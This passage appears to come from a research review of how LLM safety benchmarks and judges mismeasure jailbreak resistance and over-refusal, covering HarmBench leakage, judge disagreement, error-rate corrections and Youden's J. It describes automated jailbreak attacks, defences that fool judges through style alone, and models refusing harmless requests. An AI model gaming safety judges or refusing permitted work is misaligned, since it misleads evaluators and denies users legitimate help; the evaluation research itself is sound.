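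Target answers can leak into safety training as well as prompts. HarmBench supplies a target answer for each request, and almost all of these begin "Sure, here". Many automated attacks try to make the model start its answer with the target text. In an appendix, Beyer and colleagues measured how likely various models were to begin with this phrase when asked for a harmless blog post about a programming library. Several models with extra safety training, including one trained with circuit breakers, gave the phrase an extremely low probability. Beyer and colleagues think this is probably because the safety training used similar phrases. A model that only avoids "Sure, here" would resist these attacks even if it would still give the same harmful answer in other words.

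This evidence is indirect because the test used a single harmless prompt, did not measure harmful answers, and did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the phrase. Beyer and colleagues also describe a more direct case, R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained to withstand one automated attack. R2D2 held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed for the same target text but remained vulnerable to one that relied on that text much less.

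One remedy is to keep the test secret. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 for official grading. As *AILuminate* (2025) explains, the official prompts stay confidential so that developers can't fit their models to them. But this also prevents outside researchers from searching those prompts for faults like the ones they found in AdvBench.

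### What a single score combines

Even a large set with no leakage covers only some kinds of use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 (68%) rely on isolated exchanges of one request and one answer. Such a test can't detect a model that refuses at first but gives in when the user persists. They also found that 79% mainly report pass or fail rates, which usually count a vague hint and a full set of instructions as the same failure. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

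An overall rate also depends on how much weight each topic gets. SORRY-Bench weights its 44 topics equally. Yu and colleagues suggest taking account of how often each topic comes up in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on the topic

They apply this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual prompts in an earlier benchmark. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. The formula gives one unrefused self-harm request in about 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in about 110. The paper's table lists a much lower frequency for sexual content, which doesn't match the inputs printed beside it. These frequencies don't measure severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could do more damage than many sexual ones. Separate rates for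 each topic would let readers apply their own weights.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether HarmBench measures a single thing, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. Four of the leaderboard's prompt sets test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, too high to distinguish most of the models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67% on 398 usable prompts, separated them well.

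Their first test came from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. In a basic version, the probability that model i passes prompt j is:

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ turns the result into a probability. If HarmBench measures a single tendency, one θ per model should predict the results about as well as several.

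Stewart and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%, repeating this for five different splits. The best formula with one tendency had an average prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A formula with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests with background text and requests for copyrighted material reduced the error to 0.258 and did better in all five splits. This raised the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%.

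Copyright prompts explain much of the difference, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model memorised it as well as on whether it refuses. With those prompts removed, two tendencies still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

The second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If the score reflects one tendency, models from the two companies with the same overall level of refusal should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, but their chances differed on 13 prompts. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately for each of the three types of request, only one prompt still showed a difference. Combining different behaviours into one score may therefore have created most of the apparent differences, although the separate matching could also have hidden real ones. The groups are small, and models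 from the same company are not independent of each other. The results also come from HELM's two AI judges and a strict pass mark, and HarmBench's own classifier might give a different pattern.

A defence method could improve refusals of direct requests, weaken refusals of requests with background text, and leave the HarmBench total unchanged. Readers can't check for this if a paper doesn't state which part of HarmBench it used.

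A score on one safety test may not predict scores on others. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which covered bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and the tendency to flatter users. The models were tested both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that runs a model through several steps. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the type of scaffold explained 0.5%. Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score would distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether the combined score is useful. None of the benchmarks was a harmful-prompt set, so the study can't show how well results on AdvBench would carry over to HarmBench.

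## Judges: how an answer is scored as safe or harmful

After a model answers the prompts, a judge labels each answer safe or harmful, and two sensible judges can label the same answer differently. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. A judge that only checks for refusals would label this answer harmful, while one that checks for dangerous information would label it safe.

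### Three kinds of judge

The judge that takes the least compute is a list of refusal phrases. A program searches each answer for the phrases and counts every answer without one as harmful. One widely used list has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "Hello!", "never" and "is not". The program would therefore count a full set of harmful instructions containing "is not" as a refusal, and it would count a refusal as harmful if it used none of the listed phrases. Researchers still use this method. For example, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) detects refusals with a list of ten phrases.

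A trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned on answers already labelled safe or harmful, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 or the classifiers that come with HarmBench and BeaverTails. A classifier can only apply the categories it learned. OpenAI's Moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and in a test by Wan and colleagues it missed 35 harmful answers, 23 of which were replies to requests for misinformation.

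The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model given a written rubric. Some rubrics are a single instruction to score harm from 1 to 5, while others have many rules for borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as compliance if it gives the requested harmful content after a disclaimer. It counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable details, although a stricter rubric could reasonably count that answer as harmful.

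Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means trying to get harmful answers from a model. Of these, 39 scored answers with classifiers, 35 with language-model judges, 14 with refusal phrases and 13 with human labels, and some used several methods. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or from whatever the judge detected.

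### Refusing and being harmless

A phrase list measures the compliance rate, while most classifiers and rubrics are meant to measure the harmful-answer rate. Papers often report either one as the "attack success rate".

To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models, each of which received all 520 AdvBench prompts under an automated attack. The first author labelled every answer by hand and found 48 harmful ones. The table shows five of the judges.

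| Judge | Harmful-answer rate, Llama-2-7B | Harmful-answer rate, Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

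According to the HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 gave harmful answers more than twice as often as Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation flagged Llama-3 more often, and the human labels showed no clear difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 harmful replies by Llama-3 to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without the request, and it flagged 32 of Llama-3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. Given the number of comparisons, the HarmBench gap could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the OpenAI gap.

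All eight judges gave the same label to 928 of the 1,040 answers (89%), but most of those 928 were plainly safe. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers. High overall agreement can therefore hide wide disagreement about the few answers that determine the published rate. One person assigned the human labels, and others might have labeled some borderline answers differently.

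The harmful-answer rate also depends on which scores count as harmful. When GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted, but 1.3% if only scores of 5 did, as in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

A model can refuse more often than another and still give more harmful answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested four models on 9,415 Chinese prompts, most of them harmful requests in disguise. Kimi-K2.5 used refusal phrases in 31.7% of its answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 11.9%, yet 28.4% of Kimi's answers were labelled unsafe, compared with 23.6% of DeepSeek's. A model can avoid harm without a stock refusal, for example by steering the user towards a safer topic. Other language models assigned most of the safe and unsafe labels, and three experts checked samples.

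The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two existing defences, Vaccine and Booster, and then fine-tuned the protected model on data that included harmful examples. The combination produced the safest content according to OpenAI's moderation score, but the version with only Booster refused most often, on five of the ten test prompts. With so few prompts and only one training run, the test is too small to rank the defences.

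Phrase lists are also more accurate on some versions of a model than on others, which can distort comparisons between them. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a phrase matcher missed 7.0% of refusals from one trained version and 30.5% from another. It missed the largest share from the version with the lowest reported refusal rate, so part of the difference in reported rates came from the matcher. The paper therefore relies more on how the versions rank than on the size of the gaps.

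Fine-tuning can change how well a phrase list detects refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured how often Google's Gemma refused harmless prompts, using both a phrase list and Llama Guard 3. For the base model, before any instruction training, the phrase list gave a refusal rate of 0.4% and Llama Guard gave 3.2%. For the fine-tuned versions, Llama Guard usually gave the lower rate, probably because fine-tuned models use standard refusal phrases and base models don't. The phrase list would therefore show a larger rise in refusals than Llama Guard on the same answers.

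### Five prompt sets and five scorers

A published benchmark usually combines a prompt set with its own judge, so a difference between two benchmarks' results could come from either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two by pairing every prompt set from five benchmarks with every benchmark's scorer (the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the cutoff). All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree.

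They tested 13 open models. Four were ordinary instruction-trained models, three were "abliterated" models (their refusals had been deliberately removed), and six were popular fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers labelled that answer, so differences between scorers on a prompt set can't come from variation in a model's answers.

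| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Result on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | The answer raises an ethical concern | 57% | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A score of 4 or 5 for complying against policy | average score 2.5 out of 5 | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 20% | about 12% |
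| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | No refusal, plus specific and convincing content | 21% | about 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 97% | 97% |

The widest gap is in the last column, where the ForbiddenQuestions judge rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe and the JailbreakBench judge rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions judge gave similarly high rates on the other prompt sets, so the prompts were not the main cause of the gap. It rates nearly any answer unsafe, which makes it almost useless for telling models apart.

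Across the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, since the sample is small and the p-value was 0.05. The design also can't show whether the judge model, the rubric or the cutoff caused the variation, because each scorer combines all three.

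JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, was the most stable when the prompts changed, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. StrongREJECT's was the least stable of the four usable scorers, at 0.142. A strict rule is easier to apply consistently, but it can still give wrong scores. A scorer that requires specific details will rate vague encouragement to commit a crime as safe every time.

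The choice of benchmark hardly affected the ranks of the models at the extremes. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, a fine-tuned finance model, moved across nine of the 13 rank positions depending on the prompts and scorer. Another finance model and a medical model each moved across six. These rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, so its extreme rates can't explain the movement.

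This complicates research on defences. Safety-preserving fine-tuning is meant to protect models fine-tuned for a particular trade. The scores of rival defences often differ by less than those of a finance model and its neighbours in this ranking, so a defence could come first or fifth depending on the scorer.

The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on some kinds of harm but not on others. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.29 for privacy, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.39 for the category covering hate, harassment and violence. Within a single benchmark, privacy had an average correlation of 0.69 with the other categories. A model's privacy score on one benchmark therefore predicted its fraud or malware score there better than it predicted its privacy score on another benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as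 exploratory, partly because benchmarks may put different prompts under the same label.

They also read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Many were borderline, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers flagged any substantial explanation, while others flagged only usable steps. On subjects such as race and politics, models often refused but added an explanation, which the broader rubrics could still flag.

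### Changing the judge or its instructions

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a smaller one from StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 answers. The answers came from ten attacks on 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench requests that don't concern copyright, and included every attempt made during each attack. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower rates of harmful answers, as its stricter definition would suggest.

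The gap between the two judges' scores varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. It differed substantially even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so changing the judge could reverse the ranking of two defences built on the same starting model. A constant gap would matter little, because it would lower every model's score by the same amount. The comparison has no human labels, so it shows that at least one judge was often wrong but not which was more accurate.

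Even a fixed judge model can give very different results if someone rewords its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied each version to six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Some prompts differed in structure or gave the judge an expert persona, but these features mattered less than ordinary wording. Among three prompts with the same structure and framing, the rate moved by up to 20.1 points.

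Most of this variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful-answer rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is a matter of interpretation, so judgments can differ when the instructions leave the question open. The variation should be much smaller in a defence paper that leaves out HarmBench's copyright requests, as Beyer and colleagues did.

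The size of the swing also depended on the model being tested. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six under every wording. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had similar rates, switched ranks. As in the crossed study, large differences between models persisted when the judge changed, but small ones often didn't.

### Comparing judges with people

None of these comparisons between judges can tell how often a judge is wrong. For that, people have to label the answers too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful. They labelled 2,370 of these themselves and paid others to label 4,272 more, for a total of 6,642. (One line of the paper gives 6,442, apparently by mistake.)

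People considered only 1,437 (about 22%) of the answers the judge flagged to be harmful. Some attacks make thousands of attempts at each request, and every harmless attempt is another chance for a false alarm. One such attack seemed the most successful in one comparison but came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That correction can only lower an attack's success rate, because nobody labelled the answers that the judge had passed as safe.

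The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of which people had rated harmful. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and on average the judges did only slightly better. On answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

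The title overstates how bad judges are in general. The sample contains only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it omits the many obvious refusals that nearly every judge labels correctly. On a complete set of answers, the same judges would be right much more often. But the flagged answers make up the harmful-answer rate, so errors among them matter a great deal. The study included no defences, and the researchers suspect some would make judging even harder.

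Smaller checks have found more moderate error rates. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* reports a manual check of 56 answers that Llama Guard 3 had flagged. Of these, 39 were harmful, and seven of the other 17 were refusals. Yang and colleagues tested seven classifiers on answers to their disguised Chinese requests. The classifiers caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones.

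The style of an answer can mislead a judge even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' labels and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories, the largest increase in the experiment. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

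Safety training often changes a model's style. It may teach the model to open with an apology, add warnings or explain instead of refusing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Safety training can therefore change a model's safety score without changing how harmful its answers are.

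Human labels have already overturned one published comparison, the o1 model's clear lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, described earlier. That lead came from an automated judge, but OpenAI's researchers had also asked people to check the answers. Beyer and colleagues point out that, by those labels, 92% of o1's answers and 90% of Claude's were safe. Chance would produce a gap like that about 38% of the time. The judge had underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than five, which accounts for most of the apparent difference in safety.

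### How judge errors change the result

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

Let p be the true harmful-answer rate. Harmful answers make up a share p of the total, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Harmless answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the rate that a paper reports:

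measured rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (its TPR) and 5% of safe ones (its FPR). The measured rate of harmful answers is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%. If a defence changes only the model's style, and the TPR drops to 66%, the same 24-point fall that Eiras and colleagues found, the measured rate becomes 0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 17.2%. A paper using this judge would report an improvement of almost five points, although the model gives as many harmful answers as before.

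Judge errors can also make a defence look worse. If the new style raised the FPR from 5% to 15% and left the TPR unchanged, the measured rate would rise from 22% to 30%. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges produce more false positives on models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that can make answers incoherent. Unless someone checks the scores by hand, such a model would seem less safe than it is.

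Eiras and colleagues found that a single change of style can shift different judges' verdicts in opposite directions. The table gives the share of answers each judge would report as harmful if 20% actually were, calculated with the formula from the paper's error rates for the original answers and for the same answers written as stories.

| Judge | TPR, original → story | FPR, original → story | Measured rate when the true rate is 20% |
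|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | 35.2% → 24.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | 18.0% → 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | 29.2% → 22.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | 28.8% → 34.0% |

A defence that only turned answers into stories would appear to make the model safer with the first three judges, but less safe with Llama Guard 3. Each error rate comes from only 50 answers, so the figures are rough, especially for the smaller changes.

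If a defence leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, the measured change in the rate of harmful answers is the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR, so its direction is still right but its size is understated. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a real fall from 20% to 2% would appear as a fall from 22% to 6.7%, and the paper would report an improvement of 15.3 points instead of 18. Most of the remaining 6.7% would be false alarms, because 98% of the answers would be harmless and the judge would flag 5% of those as harmful.

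Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn the formula around and recover the true rate:

p = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The correction works only if the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two rates are close, the denominator is near zero, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result.

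The correction also needs the judge's error rates on each model. In the invented example, using the defended model's TPR of 66% gives (17.2 − 5) ÷ (66 − 5) = 20%, which is the true rate. Someone who had measured the judge only on the starting model would use 90% instead and get 14.4%. The false improvement would then be 5.6 points, larger than the 4.8 points before correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real answers to biology questions, which language models judged for correctness. For one judge, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better.

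### The cost of checking by hand

People can't label five million answers, and even a modest defence paper may produce tens of thousands. Beyer and colleagues present the case for automated judges as one of the objections to their own position. The argument is that language is ambiguous, that no rule will settle every borderline answer, and that researchers keep improving both the judges and their definitions of harm. On this view, automated judges are imperfect but "the only practical and scalable approach available".

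In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with written criteria matched the human labels most closely, well ahead of the phrase list. Large effects tend to show up whichever judge is used. Under all eight of their judges, a second attack's success rate was at least 58 points higher than the first's. In *Retokenization*, every trained version of the model was safer than the untrained one according to both Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. A defence that reduces harmful answers from 80% to 5% almost certainly works, regardless of the judge.

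The argument from cost is weaker when two defences differ by five points, and it doesn't rule out checking a sample. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers proposing a new defence read roughly 100 of its answers themselves to confirm that the judge still works. This takes a few hours, much less than developing and training a defence.

A hundred answers are enough to reveal a serious fault, such as a judge that flags refusals, but they are less useful for measuring the TPR. If 20% of answers are harmful, a random 100 will include about 20 harmful ones. A judge that caught 18 of those would have a measured TPR of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If the defence had lowered the TPR to about 66%, the judge would catch about 13 of the 20, with an interval of 41% to 85%. These intervals overlap so much that the check could easily miss the drop in TPR that produced the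 false improvement above.

With 250 answers from each model, each sample would contain about 50 harmful ones. The intervals would be roughly 78% to 97% for the starting model and 51% to 79% for the defended one, which is a fairly clear difference. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar sample size using a different method. For a judge with a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 30% and a measured rate of 30%, they calculate that about 200 hand-labelled answers, half of each kind, would narrow the confidence interval for the true rate to less than ten points, assuming the judge has scored a very large number of other answers.

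Which answers researchers read matters as much as how many they read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked only the answers that the judge flagged as harmful, which reveals false alarms but can't reveal harmful answers that the judge missed. If a defence changed the style of a model's answers in a way that hid harm from the judge, it would easily pass such a check. The sample therefore has to include answers that the judge labelled safe, from both the starting model and the defended one.

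## Refusal of harmless requests, and papers that do not measure it

Even with a good judge, measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts. Most models answer nearly all everyday requests, so the standard tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest, one of the most widely used of these tests, contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts, along with 200 harmful ones for contrast. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a question about how to stab a balloon to pop it. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "stab" will fail this test, even if it has never given a harmful answer.

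OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *RefusalBench*). A language model wrote the prompts, which made the size possible but let in some unclear cases. A third dataset, CoCoNot, includes a "contrast set" of requests that a model should answer even though they resemble ones it should decline. Beyer and colleagues count 1,306 CoCoNot examples similar to those in XSTest and recommend the contrast set partly because XSTest is so small. They knew of no work on defences that had used the contrast set.

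The over-refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Many researchers sort answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, such as an answer that declines at first and then helps. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programming model DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 12.8% of harmless prompts and partly refused another 8.3%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore about 21% if partial refusals count and 13% if they don't.

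### The missing harmless half

Tests of attacks on models usually contain only harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, added harmless requests to one such test. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Then they repeated both lists with the text disguised, a common way to get around a model's refusals.

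| Share of requests refused | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The four models refused 91% to 99% of the disguised harmful requests, but they treated disguised harmless requests very differently. Llama refused disguised requests whatever they asked for, while Qwen still answered 70% of the harmless ones. When the text was disguised, Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but most of that rise probably has little to do with recognising harm, because its refusals of harmless requests rose by 62 points. A paper that tested only disguised harmful requests would miss these differences, and the four models would look about equally safe.

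Youden's J, a standard measure for diagnostic tests, combines the two rates:

J = (harmful prompts refused ÷ harmful prompts) − (harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts)

A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything, nothing, or a random 90% of requests has a J of 0, because it refuses harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this quantity the "harm gap". Disguising the text lowered it from 0.82 to 0 for Llama and from 0.81 to 0.61 for Qwen.

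They also followed one model through the three stages of a published training recipe. The share of disguised harmful requests it refused fell from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance and, if anything, looks like a small loss of safety. Over the same stages J rose from 0.20 to 0.46, which means that the share of disguised harmless requests it refused fell from about 79% to 48%. The training had made the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but the usual measure did not show this improvement.

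Refusing all disguised text may be defensible, since few people would disguise an innocent question. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on this and argue only that the refusal rate for harmful requests can't be used to tell whether a model does so. The size of the effect also varies with the disguise. With another one, Llama's J was 0.18 instead of 0. On two of the four models, the drop came mainly from the instructions that accompanied the disguised text rather than the disguise itself.

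### A falling J behind a steady refusal rate

The same problem can arise with undisguised requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks for AI models, each in three versions that differ in the target protein. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous germ in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs in the dual-use version. They calculated J from the refusal rates for the dual-use and benign versions. The table shows five of the 19 models they tested in May 2026.

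| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, J fell by 65% while the refusal rate for dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, so a safety report that gave only the dual-use rate would have shown no change. The refusal rate for all prompts rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, but 21 of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused were about ordinary human proteins. Anyone who equates more refusals with more safety would have mistaken this rise for an improvement.

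This doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the change. Weidener and colleagues accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's online service, which may filter requests separately from the model. Their judges attributed 99.8% of the refusals to safety policy, which suggests a small number of stock responses.

J also depends heavily on the harmful prompts. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them is not always right. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with a separate list of 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, the J of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super rose from 0.064 to 0.889, while that of GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.379 to 0.064. The Claude figures stayed the same. A paper that reports J therefore needs to name both prompt sets and give the refusal rate on each.

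### Why a capability score is no substitute

Beyer and colleagues write that many papers on defences include capability tests but no over-refusal test. They don't give a count, but two of the five papers compared earlier had no over-refusal figures. Capability tests don't measure over-refusal, since a model can pass an arithmetic test and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs on the same models. It tested 11 add-on defences, which leave the model's weights unchanged. PPL blocks requests whose wording is statistically unusual. Self-Defend has the model examine a request before answering it, and Self-Exam has it examine its own answer. SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of each request. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The everyday requests come from Open Assistant, a collection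 of real user queries.

| Add-on defence | Harmful prompts accepted | XSTest harmless prompts refused | Everyday requests refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 81% |
| PPL | 7.0% | 18.0% | 42.9% | 81% |
| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Self-Exam | 7.5% | 19.2% | 5.1% | 81% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 55% |

PPL made the model refuse 43% of everyday requests but left accuracy unchanged on GSM8K and on harder questions about health, law and mathematics. A paper that ran only those accuracy tests could have reported that PPL did not reduce the model's usefulness. SmoothLLM hardly affected refusals but lowered maths accuracy by 26 points, so refusal rates would not have predicted accuracy either.

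XSTest also understated how often PPL refuses harmless requests, putting the rate at 18.0%. Its prompts are harmless but contain alarming words, whereas PPL reacts to any unusual wording. A defence that refuses for a reason the test designers didn't foresee can do better on the specialised test than in ordinary use, so a sample of everyday requests is worth including too. The refusal figures that Zhang, Chen and colleagues report are a strong argument against their advice that rule-based filters such as PPL are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. They recommend these because the filters reduce capability the least and add the least to running costs.

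The largest increase in refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, from 0.4% to 80.8%, came from Self-Defend on Mistral-7B. The share of harmful prompts that the model accepted fell from 28% to 1%, but J still dropped from about 0.72 to 0.18 because of the added refusals.

All these figures are for full refusals only. The paper's partial-refusal figures don't seem to follow a single rule, because for one combination of model and defence the full and partial rates add up to more than 100%. The percentages for everyday requests also fit about 254 prompts rather than the 1,000 the paper describes. With either number of prompts, a 41-point rise would be far too large to be due to chance.

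### An experiment that measured both sides

Evidence from add-on defences does not show whether safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured the over-refusal that their own training method caused and then tried to reduce it.

They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of requests disguised as role-play, hypothetical questions and the like. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 64 times, and three classifiers voted on every answer. A prompt's difficulty was the share of its answers that at least two classifiers marked as harmful:

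difficulty = harmful answers ÷ 64

The model gave no harmful answers to 2,607 of the prompts and only harmful answers to five. The remaining 2,388 were suitable for training because each had at least one harmful answer to correct and at least one safe answer for the model to imitate.

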